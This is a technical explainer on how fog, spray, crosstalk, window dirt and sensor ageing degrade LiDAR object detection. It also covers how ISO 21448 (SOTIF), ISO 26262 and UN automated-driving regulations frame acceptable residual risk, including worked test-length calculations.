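# Specifying acceptable residual risk for learned LiDAR perception under sensor degradation

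## How LiDAR perception degrades and what residual risk means

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Many automated vehicles carry at least one, and a neural network turns the measurements into a list of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. Rain, fog, snow, dirt and interference degrade the measurements, so the network makes more mistakes, some of which can injure people. The international standard ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough for the situation. Safety measures cannot remove the danger completely, and residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that remains after all of them have been applied.

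### From laser pulse to detected object

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of near-infrared light and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so an object whose echo arrives after a time t is at distance R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. For example, an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the object is 30 m away. Encoders record the beam's direction, which together with the distance gives one point in space. The sensor joins the points of one sweep using its own clock and angle encoders, but joining several sweeps requires outside information on the vehicle's motion, typically from inertial sensors or satellite positioning (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*). The result is a point cloud, which holds three coordinates and the strength of the echo, called its intensity, for each point.

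A LiDAR receiver records light intensity over time, but the sensor reports only the strongest two or three peaks, sometimes only one, so most of the received signal never reaches the point cloud. This loses little useful information in clear air but a great deal in fog.

A learned detector takes the point cloud and returns boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class such as "car" and a confidence score. The points come as an unordered list, so most designs first sort them into a grid. VoxelNet, an early design, divides space into equal cells, summarises the points in each cell and runs three-dimensional convolutions over the result. PointPillars replaces the cells with vertical columns, which allows much faster two-dimensional convolutions, and PV-RCNN uses both coarse cells and raw points. A segmentation network instead gives every point a label, such as road, car or vegetation.

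A detector can miss a real object (a false negative) or report a ghost object that isn't there (a false positive). Evaluators decide whether a detection is correct using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the reported box and the true box share, divided by the total volume they cover. If a box of the right size sits 1 m too far forward on a 4 m car, the overlap is 3 m long, the union is 5 m long, and the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but as one missed object and one ghost object at 0.7, even though a vehicle that braked for the box would very probably stop in time. Segmentation uses the same calculation with points instead of volume.

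Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall in one score. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually adds false boxes. AP is the mean precision over a fixed set of recall levels, and a perfect score is 100.

### What fog, rain and snow do to the points

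Water droplets absorb and scatter laser light. Part of the pulse never gets to the object, part of the echo never gets back, and some of the scattered light returns to the sensor as an echo of its own. The first two losses follow a simple relation. For an extended target, meaning a surface wide enough to catch the whole beam, the received power P at distance R is

P(R) ∝ exp(−2aR) / R²

where a is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the air removes light from the beam. The division by R² holds in clear air too, because reflected light spreads out and the receiver collects a shrinking share of it. The exponential is the effect of the weather, with a factor of 2 for the way out and the way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, derive the relation from a linear model of the sensor's optics, on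 the assumption that the fog is equally dense everywhere.

Weather stations report visibility rather than extinction, but extinction can be calculated from visibility. Meteorological optical range V is the distance at which 5% of the light remains. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, set exp(−aV) = 0.05, where a is the extinction coefficient, and obtain a = −ln(0.05)/V, or about 3/V. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so its extinction coefficient is above 0.003 per metre.

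The table applies the relation to three fogs. The last column gives the maximum range at which a sensor can detect a target in each fog, assuming that its maximum range for the same target in clear air is 200 m and that the minimum detectable echo is unchanged.

| Visibility V | Extinction a (per metre) | Echo from 30 m, as a share of its clear-air strength | Reach of a sensor that manages 200 m in clear air |
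|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 74% | 113 m |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 30% | 60 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 2.7% | 31 m |

These figures are idealised. Visibility describes how fog affects visible light, but it does not determine droplet size, which also affects how much the fog attenuates and backscatters a laser. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) examines this dependence. Real fog also drifts in banks, so two neighbouring beams can lose quite different amounts of light.

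Backscatter adds false points. Hahner and colleagues treat fog as a "soft" target spread along the beam, in front of the "hard" target that the sensor is meant to measure. The sensor reports the distance of whichever produces the higher peak. If the fog's peak is higher, a point that belongs on a car appears in mid-air close to the sensor. In their recordings, beams that hit a hillside at moderate range produced few false points, while beams into open space produced many because there was no solid echo to exceed the fog's. Unfortunately, this means false points concentrate where the way is clear.

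Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how much the peak search discards. They recorded the full light curve from a LiDAR they had built, aimed at parked cars 10 to 20 m away through artificial fog, and grouped the recordings by how much of the cars' clear-air echo survived. Where less than 40% survived, the true surface was the strongest peak for only 11.6% of the beams aimed at the cars and among the top three for 34.9%. In the mildest group, where at least 70% survived, the top three peaks included the surface for 87.1%. By the range relation, a car at 15 m keeps 40% of its echo in uniform fog with roughly 100 m visibility, so the worst group does not require unusual fog. This comparison is loose because the artificial fog was patchy.

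Natural weather also thins the point cloud, mostly at a distance. In the driving dataset *MUSES* (2024), an average scan holds 62,862 points in clear weather and 41,377 in fog. The share of points beyond 40 m falls from 12.66% to 3.28%, leaving about a sixth as many distant points. Rain and snow cause the same kind of scattering with larger, sparser particles, but their effect on the totals is less clear. Snow scans contain slightly more points than clear ones (63,713), yet only 8.59% lie beyond 40 m. Rain scans contain about 15% fewer points than clear ones, with a slightly higher share beyond 40 m. The comparison is rough because the scenes differed between conditions, but the snow figures still suggest that point counts are an unreliable test of sensor health.

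Detectors lose accuracy accordingly. Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on clear-weather scenes and tested it on real recordings. For cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, AP was 77.05 in clear weather, 70.17 in light fog and 46.00 in dense fog. The test scenes differed here too, so fog may not explain the entire drop. Adding simulated fog to the training data raised the dense-fog score only to 47.38. PointPillars gained more, from 35.23 to 39.14, but still scored well below PV-RCNN. A plausible reason for the small gains is that training can teach a network to ignore false points but cannot recover echoes that the sensor discarded.

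Fog can make a LiDAR detector report objects that don't exist as well as miss real ones. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) tested PV-RCNN in increasingly dense simulated fog. The detector's range shrank as the fog thickened, and in the densest fog it also reported nonexistent vehicles and pedestrians close to the car.

### Windows, wet roads, other sensors and wear

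Every LiDAR pulse leaves and returns through a protective window. Mud, ice or a film of water on the window weakens or blocks the beams that pass through the affected patch, and a drop can also bend them. This leaves a hole or a sparse sector in the point cloud that moves with the vehicle. Fog removes the most distant points first, whereas a patch of mud removes points at all distances in one direction, including those from a pedestrian 5 m away.

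Wet roads degrade LiDAR data in two ways. First, a film of water acts as a mirror and reflects the pulse forwards, so little of it returns to the sensor and points on the road surface disappear. Some of the reflected light may also hit an object and return by the same route, which makes the sensor plot a mirror image of that object below the road. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) attributes ghost points in general to such indirect paths via reflective or transparent surfaces, including glass. Second, tyres throw up spray. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), a curtain of water mist cut the points on the front of a car from 757 to around 300, with little variation between mist 2 m and 8 m away. Zendel and colleagues looked for this kind of degradation in ordinary driving data by running classifiers over the camera images of a public dataset, A2D2. They inspected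 by hand the point clouds of the 639 frames flagged for airborne particles, and judged 181 strongly degraded and another 245 slightly degraded. Many of these frames showed spray on wet motorways, where points were missing from both the road and the vehicles on it.

Crosstalk is interference from another LiDAR. A sensor cannot always distinguish its own echo from another LiDAR's pulse at a similar frequency, and if it times the wrong one, it plots a point at a meaningless distance. *Robo3D* (2023), a robustness benchmark, describes the result as noisy points at middle range between the sensors. The other LiDAR's pulse can arrive directly or after bouncing off something. *SSCATeR* (2025), a paper on detecting drones with LiDAR, attributed 20 of one detector's 106 false positives and 33 of another's 332 to crosstalk. Direct crosstalk produced far more stray points than indirect crosstalk, but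 they were much brighter than any drone. The fewer, dimmer points from indirect crosstalk looked like a drone and caused 21 of the second detector's 33 crosstalk errors. A stray point matters more when it resembles what the network has learned to detect. The sky is an easier backdrop than a street, so these proportions may not carry over to cars.

An object can have gaps in the scan, or vanish from it, when a matt black surface absorbs the pulse, glass lets it through to whatever lies behind, or strong light saturates the receiver. Points are also lost when a beam drops out. One of the sensor's laser channels stops delivering data, in all directions or only some, and a line of points goes missing from every scan. Near objects remain visible because many lines cross them, but a distant pedestrian may have been covered by only two or three lines before the loss.

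Motion distorts the point cloud without removing points. On a vehicle moving at 108 km/h, a scanner that takes a tenth of a second per turn travels 3 m during each turn. It therefore measures the first and last points of a scan from positions 3 m apart, and a straight wall comes out skewed. Software can largely correct for the vehicle's own motion given an accurate estimate of that motion, but correcting for the movement of other road users is harder.

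Ageing degrades LiDAR more slowly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known forms. A worn laser diode emits less light, which shortens the range. An aged photodetector loses sensitivity and adds noise, which produces spurious points. Wear in a rotating scanner reduces the scan rate, resolution and field of view, and failing timing electronics drop whole frames. Cold makes these problems worse in rotating units because lubricants thicken and materials become brittle. Solid-state sensors have no moving parts, but *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) finds little long-term data on their reliability.

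The range relation also shows roughly how ageing and weather combine. If the laser in the table's example loses half its power, its reach falls from 200 m to 141 m in clear air and from 31 m to about 27 m in fog with 50 m visibility. Exponential attenuation dominates in dense fog, so a stronger laser would extend the range only slightly there.

### Broken part or working sensor

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element of the vehicle to fail. A dying laser diode is a clear example. Fog is a different problem because the sensor still meets its specifications, but those specifications are inadequate for the weather. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this second kind of problem, and its scope excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 (ISO, 2022). *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021)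 describes functional safety as inward-looking, concerned with malfunctioning components, and SOTIF as outward-looking, concerned with what sensors and perception can cope with.

A blocked sensor window can fit both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Possenti and colleagues class dirt on the window as an environmental effect and assign it to ISO 21448, which seems right if the laser, receiver and electronics all work. But mud on the window is also an abnormal condition that can make the sensor fail, which is nearly word for word the definition of a fault in ISO 26262. If the sensor has a washer, the classification depends on why the mud remains. If the washer's pump has burnt out, the case belongs to ISO 26262 because a part broke. If the pump runs but the jet is too weak for wet clay, the case belongs to ISO 21448. It also belongs to ISO 21448 if the design never considered clay, but as an insufficiency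 of specification. In all three cases, the point cloud has the same hole and the detector misses the same pedestrian.

Whoever adds up the vehicle's risk has to count the risk to that pedestrian exactly once. It could be missed entirely if the hardware team leaves mud to the SOTIF team and the SOTIF team assumes that the washer works. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the extra effort needed to keep the two sets of analyses consistent, but the blocked window shows why that effort is necessary.

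### From fog to a collision

Both standards define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury to people, so damage to the vehicle alone does not count. A detector cannot injure anyone by itself, so an account of SOTIF has to describe the chain of events from the weather to the injury.

An automated car is travelling at 50 km/h in fog with 50 m visibility, and a broken-down car is stationary in its lane. The fog is the triggering condition, the specific circumstance that starts the chain of events. It activates a performance insufficiency, which is an existing technical limit. In this case, the detector needs more points on a car than the sensor delivers in such fog. The detector misses the stationary car, so the planning software has no obstacle to react to and the automated car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. If nothing else intervenes,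 the cars collide and people are hurt. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout without defining it, and suggests defining it, in substance, as behaviour which can lead to a hazard.

Whether this chain ends in a collision depends on how long the detector keeps missing the obstacle. Suppose the first usable echoes come from 31 m, as in the table, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second's delay. It then needs 23 m to stop. At ten scans per second it covers 1.4 m between scans, which leaves about six scans in which to detect the obstacle. One miss is harmless, but six in a row use up the margin. Braking at 8 m/s² would add roughly three scans. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) centres its refinement of the ISO 21448 model on the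 idea that danger typically comes from a pattern of errors over time and seldom from a single wrong frame. Two detectors with the same overall miss rate can therefore pose very different risks if one scatters its misses and the other repeatedly misses the same car.

Harm depends just as much on the surroundings. If the broken-down car had been on the verge, the same misses would have had no consequence. If its driver had pulled away in time, Czarnecki and Kuwajima would count the harm as avoided by that driver's reaction. Ghost objects can also lead to a crash, as when fog produces a phantom car, the vehicle brakes hard for it, and the driver behind runs into the vehicle.

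A drop in AP from 77 to 46 shows none of this. AP counts every car in the scene, whether it is in the lane or parked behind a hedge, and treats each frame separately. It also doesn't account for how often a vehicle meets dense fog or how fast it drives there. The acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 applies to the whole vehicle and may be, for example, a maximum rate of injuries per hour, which a developer cannot measure by testing the detector alone. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that the standard suggests breaking such a criterion down into performance that a component can demonstrate, but that the standard is vague about how to do so. Evidence for acceptable residual risk has to link how much the model's error grows when the points degrade to how often people are harmed as a result.

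## What the standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 sets out a procedure for arguing that a vehicle is safe enough, but it contains no numerical error limit for a detector. To decide how many pedestrians a network may miss in fog, a developer has to choose and justify a limit on harm for the whole vehicle, then work out the network's error limit from it.

Work on the standard began in 2016. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard, which extended the scope to every level of driving automation, in June 2022. ISO (2022) lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input and to environmental conditions among the causes of hazardous behaviour, and notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard therefore covers a LiDAR detector that fails in rain.

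### From hazards to causes

Clause 5 covers the specification and design of the function. Clause 6 starts from the vehicle's behaviour and does not yet consider the sensors. The developer lists hazardous behaviours, such as failing to brake for a stationary car or braking hard for no reason, and the hazards each can create. The developer can then drop a behaviour from the analysis only if each of its hazards either injures nobody or is controllable in general, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. Braking for a ghost object stays in the analysis because the driver behind cannot always react in time and rear-end collisions injure people.

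The developer also has to analyze what happens outside the ODD, because a car whose ODD excludes dense fog can still drive into a fog bank.

ISO 26262 grades hazards more finely than ISO 21448. It rates severity of harm from S0 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3, and combines the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. Low combinations get no ASIL and need only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its hazard evaluation and rates severity and controllability only as zero or more than zero. Putze and colleagues see this as a possible step backwards and complain that the standard gives no general reason for it. They also note that a zero for controllability ("controllable in general") still allows an occasional injury, whereas a zero for severity ("no resulting harm") does not.

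Some hazards that receive no ASIL under ISO 26262 still need an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a driver assistance feature that allows hands-off driving on suitable roads. If perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature can switch on when the driver should be steering. The paper's ISO 26262 analysis assigned no ASIL because the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. But it rated the hazard S2 and C2, both above zero, so ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion. A LiDAR detector can likewise have no ASIL and still require a full SOTIF analysis.

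Under Clause 7, the developer searches systematically for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them, using expert knowledge and methods that reason from cause to effect or from effect to cause. For a LiDAR detector, the triggering conditions include fog, spray and mud. The developer then judges whether the vehicle's response to each condition is acceptable. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may put specific road users at unreasonable risk. A detector that usually misses wheelchair users in falling snow could still perform well when averaged over all objects and all weather. Because such encounters are rare, the vehicle might meet the first requirement and still fail the second.

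If the response isn't acceptable, under Clause 8 the developer can improve the system, restrict the function, hand control to a driver or address foreseeable misuse. Restricting the function can help even if the detector stays the same. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 50 km/h in dense fog, had about six scans to detect the obstacle. At 30 km/h it needs only 10 m to stop and has about 25 scans. A miss rate that is unacceptable at one speed can be tolerable at a lower one, which is a good reason for the standard not to prescribe a miss rate. After any change the developer updates the specification and repeats the analysis.

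### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Dense fog with a stationary car ahead belongs in Area 2 for any developer who has thought of it. A plume of steam from a manhole that the network reports as a lorry might belong in Area 3, if nobody on the team had considered steam. Once a test vehicle brakes for the plume and an engineer works out why, the scenario moves to Area 2. If the team then retrains the network and the vehicle no longer brakes for the plume, the scenario moves to Area 1.

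Clause 9 requires a verification and validation strategy. The developer must choose test methods, set validation targets that together support the acceptance criterion, and explain why the amount of testing is sufficient. The tests must cover the relevant scenarios well enough, so even a long drive in good weather does not support a claim about fog.

Clause 10 covers known scenarios, for which the developer can test the sensors, planning software and actuators separately before testing the whole vehicle. Clause 11 covers unknown hazardous scenarios, for which the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A simulated-fog test cannot reveal unknown scenarios, because fog must already be known as a condition to simulate. Road driving can reveal them, but only fairly common ones. If a hazardous scenario occurs once in 100,000 hours on average, a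 30,000-hour test has only a 26% chance of encountering it.

Under Clause 12, the developer reviews the combined evidence, argues that the vehicle has achieved SOTIF and recommends for or against release. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, requires a process for monitoring vehicles in use. Among other things, the manufacturer can use this process to check whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate. This safeguard is important because pre-release tests can reveal little about Area 3.

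### Requirements and examples

Clauses 5 to 13 are normative, so a developer who claims compliance must follow them. They contain few binding "shall" statements, which Putze and colleagues found only in the subsections on objectives, where the wording is abstract. Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require developers to quantify risk, so a developer can comply with a purely qualitative acceptance criterion.

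All of the standard's numerical material is in its four annexes, which are informative, meaning that they offer guidance and examples nobody has to follow. In the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the main text ends on page 57 and the annexes run from page 58 to page 178. The annexes in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, included guidance on verifying perception systems and on machine learning.

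Putze and colleagues contrast ISO 21448 with stricter safety standards that contain more requirements, namely ISO 26262, aerospace standards and UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. Civil aviation requires its worst category of failure to occur less than once in a billion hours. That limit applies to a condition of the whole aircraft, so it would not set a limit for a detector either.

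Developers have less freedom to avoid numbers in practice than on paper. Putze and colleagues point out that a developer who adopts a criterion such as "at most one severe injury in 100 million hours" then has to quantify, or at least estimate, everything that connects the vehicle's behaviour to such injuries.

### Four rationales for an acceptance criterion

ISO follows ISO 26262 in defining unreasonable risk as a risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot measure this, so Clause 6 names four rationales that can support a criterion, and permits others.

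*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be no worse than an existing one. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing a vehicle that only drives on motorways in fair weather with all human driving, including on icy lanes at night, makes the vehicle look safer than it is. A fair baseline for a LiDAR vehicle would cover the same roads and, if the statistics are detailed enough, the same weather.

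A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year in clear weather and causes 30 in fog. The balance is positive, but the people injured in fog may not be the people who benefited. GAMAB permits similar trade-offs because it also compares totals. Clause 7 limits these trade-offs by protecting specific road users, but the standard gives no figure for how much additional risk a group may bear.

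A developer who follows "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) keeps reducing the risk until further measures would be impracticable or out of proportion to the benefit. Crash statistics cannot show whether the developer has done this. If a heated sensor window costs little and would prevent many missed objects in freezing rain, the developer should fit it even if the vehicle already outperforms human drivers. However, ALARP does not guarantee a low risk, since the developer might run out of cheap measures while the risk is still high.

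Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Railway engineers conventionally take this rate to be 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and let a new technical system add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵. For someone who spends 400 hours a year near automated vehicles, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. MEM limits the risk to each individual, so unlike a positive risk balance, it does not let gains for one person offset losses for another.

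ALARP and MEM involve no comparison with a driver, and a developer may choose just one of the four principles. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that together these principles ensure a residual risk no greater than that of a competent human driver. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one further rationale in the literature, "effectively no fleet incidents", and observe that a more conservative benchmark generally means more testing. This gives developers a financial reason to prefer a lenient benchmark, and the standard's main safeguard is its requirement that they document and justify their choice.

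### The calculation in Annex C.2

The annex works through an example about automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes when it predicts a collision. The hazardous behaviour is braking without cause, which can lead the driver behind to run into the car. The simplest version of the example compares the rate of such braking with the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between human-caused collisions is

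B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million km. The annex suggests a high estimate for M and a low one for A, which makes B longer and the criterion stricter. A safety factor can tighten it further.

This comparison treats every unnecessary braking as though it caused a collision. The annex also gives a more refined version, which allows for the fact that most do not:

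A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of a given harm, and R_HB is the corresponding rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the surroundings make harm possible when the behaviour occurs, for example because another car is close behind. P(C|E), where C stands for a loss of control, is the probability that nobody can then control the situation. P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome reaches the severity of harm in question.

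All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the acceptable rate of severe injury is 10⁻⁸ per hour. When the car brakes for a ghost object, another car is close behind in 5% of cases. Its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 2% of the collisions cause a severe injury. The three probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁴, so one unnecessary braking in 10,000 leads to a severe injury. The tolerable rate of unnecessary braking is therefore

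R_HB = 10⁻⁸ / (0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

or once in 10,000 hours.

The developer next needs to know how long to test. If unnecessary braking happens independently and at a constant rate R_HB, the probability of seeing none in t hours is exp(−R_HB × t), by the Poisson distribution. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

t = −ln(1 − confidence) / R_HB = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 30,000 hours

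Testing the injury rate directly would use 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴ and take about 300 million hours. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would finish the 10⁻⁴ test in a month and the 10⁻⁸ test in about 820 years. The calculation is attractive because it shortens the test this much, but the reduction depends on the three probabilities.

ISO uses α for confidence, whereas Betschinske and colleagues follow the usual statistical convention and use it for the permitted probability of wrongly passing a bad system. Anyone who mistakenly enters a confidence level of 0.95 as α in their version of the formula gets a test of about 500 hours.

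The test also fails many acceptable vehicles. A vehicle that brakes unnecessarily at half the tolerable rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an event, and even one that does so at a tenth of the tolerable rate fails about a quarter of the time. The developer can plan in advance to allow one event, but the test then takes about 47,000 hours. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the developer may not extend a failed test, because the extra chance to pass would raise the probability of accepting an unsafe vehicle. If the behaviour was severe enough, the developer has to modify the system and start again.

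### Objections to the calculation

In their analysis of how the standard handles quantities, Putze and colleagues first note that ISO defines a hazard in terms of "hazardous behaviour", which it leaves undefined. Defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour caused by triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies would be circular, because the definitions of those two terms already refer to it. The circularity extends to SOTIF, whose definition depends on those of hazard and functional insufficiency. Putze and colleagues avoid this by defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and building the other definitions from there. The missing definition matters to a developer who wants to count hazardous behaviours over 30,000 hours, because someone has to decide whether a brief touch of the brakes counts, and two teams could count the same drive differently.

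Their next objection is that P(C|E) depends only on the surroundings in the annex's notation, when it can also depend on what the car did and why. If most unnecessary braking happens in fog, for example because of ghost objects, the driver behind is usually in fog too, sees the brake lights late and has less chance of avoiding a collision. The probability of losing control might then be 40%, compared with 10% over all driving. A car that brakes unnecessarily once in 10,000 hours would cause severe injuries at four times the acceptable rate but would still pass the road test.

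The formula also covers just one hazardous behaviour. A vehicle can injure people by failing to brake, by braking without cause or by swerving, and the acceptable rate has to cover all of these if they lead to the same harm. If a developer runs the calculation separately for five behaviours and gives each the full 10⁻⁸, the total can reach five times the limit. Putze and colleagues add up the routes to harm instead:

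P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The sum runs over every identified combination of T, B and E, and each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the chain. The formula uses "at most" because some combinations can occur together, and the sum then counts them twice.

This version is sounder, but it assumes that harm arises only through combinations that someone has identified, so it does not cover Area 3. A road test of the whole vehicle does, because it counts unnecessary braking whether or not anyone can explain it. Dividing the risk more finely by cause reduces the testing each part needs, but makes the result depend more on the list of causes being complete.

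The last objection is that the annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data, even though they can depend on the vehicle under test. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice plates falling from lorries. A vehicle whose route planner favours motorways spends more time behind lorries, so it is more exposed to this hazard. Similarly, a LiDAR vehicle that slows down in fog has more cars close behind it than the human drivers whose data supplied the 5%. Each probability needs evidence for the particular vehicle, or a reason why other data are adequate.

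Betschinske and colleagues accept most of this but still rate the method well, calling it mathematically clear and ready to use if the developer verifies the assumptions and documents the evidence. They say the decomposition depends only on the intended function and so requires no knowledge of the system's internals. This is hard to reconcile with the objection, which they also report, that the probabilities depend on the system. The claim may hold for emergency braking, which acts rarely and leaves the driving to a person, but it is much less convincing for a vehicle that chooses its own speed and route.

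They also criticize the calculation for including no uncertainty about the three probabilities. If the 2% came from two severe injuries in 100 collisions, the true figure could be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. Using 6% would triple the length of the test.

Another part of Annex C, based on a proposal by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, calculates the expected rate of the hazardous behaviour itself by multiplying the frequency of the triggering condition by the probability that the vehicle fails when it occurs. Suppose the tolerable rate of failing to brake is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and weather and traffic data show, at 97.5% confidence, that the vehicle meets a stationary obstacle in dense fog at most once in 1,000 hours. If this were the only trigger, the vehicle could fail in one such encounter in 1,000 and still meet the tolerable rate. About 3,700 independent encounters without a failure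 would demonstrate this at 97.5% confidence, and combining the two results would give at least 95% confidence that the vehicle meets the tolerable rate. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without a failure. These numbers are invented too, but they show how evidence about one kind of weather could support a claim about the whole vehicle.

A second edition of the standard is under way and could resolve some of these problems. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) shows that the study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. The project's published scope matches that of the 2022 edition and does not show whether the definitions or Annex C will change. A working draft must still go through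 several rounds of comments and voting, so the 2022 edition will remain in force at the end of 2026.

### Guidance for AI and for automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers safety requirements for AI elements in road vehicles, the data used to train and test them, and the argument that they meet their requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm explain that it applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model and the risk can be linked to the model's behaviour. It complements the older standards without replacing them.

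In their hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues traced the wrongful activation back through a tree of possible causes, one of which was a hidden problem in what the model had learned. A LiDAR network might, for instance, learn to locate cars using points from the road surface, then fail on wet roads where those points disappear. An engineer who checked only the sensor would find it working within its specifications. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend that teams turn a general acceptance criterion into validation targets for particular classes of scenario, which is consistent with setting a separate target for each kind of weather. However, they do not work through the arithmetic in their example. They assume that the residual risk exceeds the criterion and propose additional measures.

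ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for automated driving systems. A draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues suggested that a level 3 system, which drives without constant supervision but can ask a person to take over, needs about as much real-world test driving as a current level 2 system, which a driver supervises throughout. They doubt, with good reason, that this follows from the risk calculation. Consider a car that fails to brake for a stationary vehicle. At level 2, an attentive driver might prevent nine collisions out of ten, so the probability that the driver doesn't prevent the collision is 0.1. At level 3, the person may be reading, and that probability might rise to 0.9. The tolerable rate of failing to brake then falls by a factor of nine, and the test becomes nine times longer. A similar amount of test driving could still be reasonable if most of the evidence for safety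 came from other sources.

### Type approval

ISO standards are voluntary, but regulations can make them hard to avoid. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, and Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on the basis that it met this regulation. According to Putze and colleagues, the regulation requires the people who audit a manufacturer to be competent in ISO 21448. German law goes further by requiring a safety assessment that reflects the state of the art and accepting compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient. The gaps in the standard therefore matter for approval, because an authority can receive a compliant safety argument that has a qualitative criterion but no figure for how often the LiDAR misses a pedestrian in fog.

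On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UN body for vehicle rules, voted for a broader regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to run a safety management system, which organises safety work across the company, and present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. That criterion is essentially the one in ISO 21448. The draft covers several vehicle categories, including cars, buses and goods vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

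The UN regulation, provisionally number 185, will still legally be a draft at the end of 2026, although some reports say it has been "adopted". The United Nations (2026) notified the member states of the relevant treaty on 30 July 2026 and gave them until the end of January 2027 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will then be adopted and enter into force on the same day. It will not apply in a country that objected.

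WP.29 also considered a parallel global technical regulation, which countries can use as a basis for national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must combine virtual tests, track tests and real-world driving, and document a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task. Monitoring and reporting continue after the vehicles go on sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which covers the earlier draft, adds that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and that vehicles must be able to record safety-relevant data about the driving system. For LiDAR, these records could show whether near misses cluster in particular weather, if they include enough information about the conditions.

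What the regulations require in practice will depend largely on how approval authorities interpret "unreasonable risk" when a manufacturer submits its first safety case. The UN working party on automated vehicles was still revising a guidance and interpretation document at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

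## Deriving tolerable perception errors from a vehicle-level risk limit

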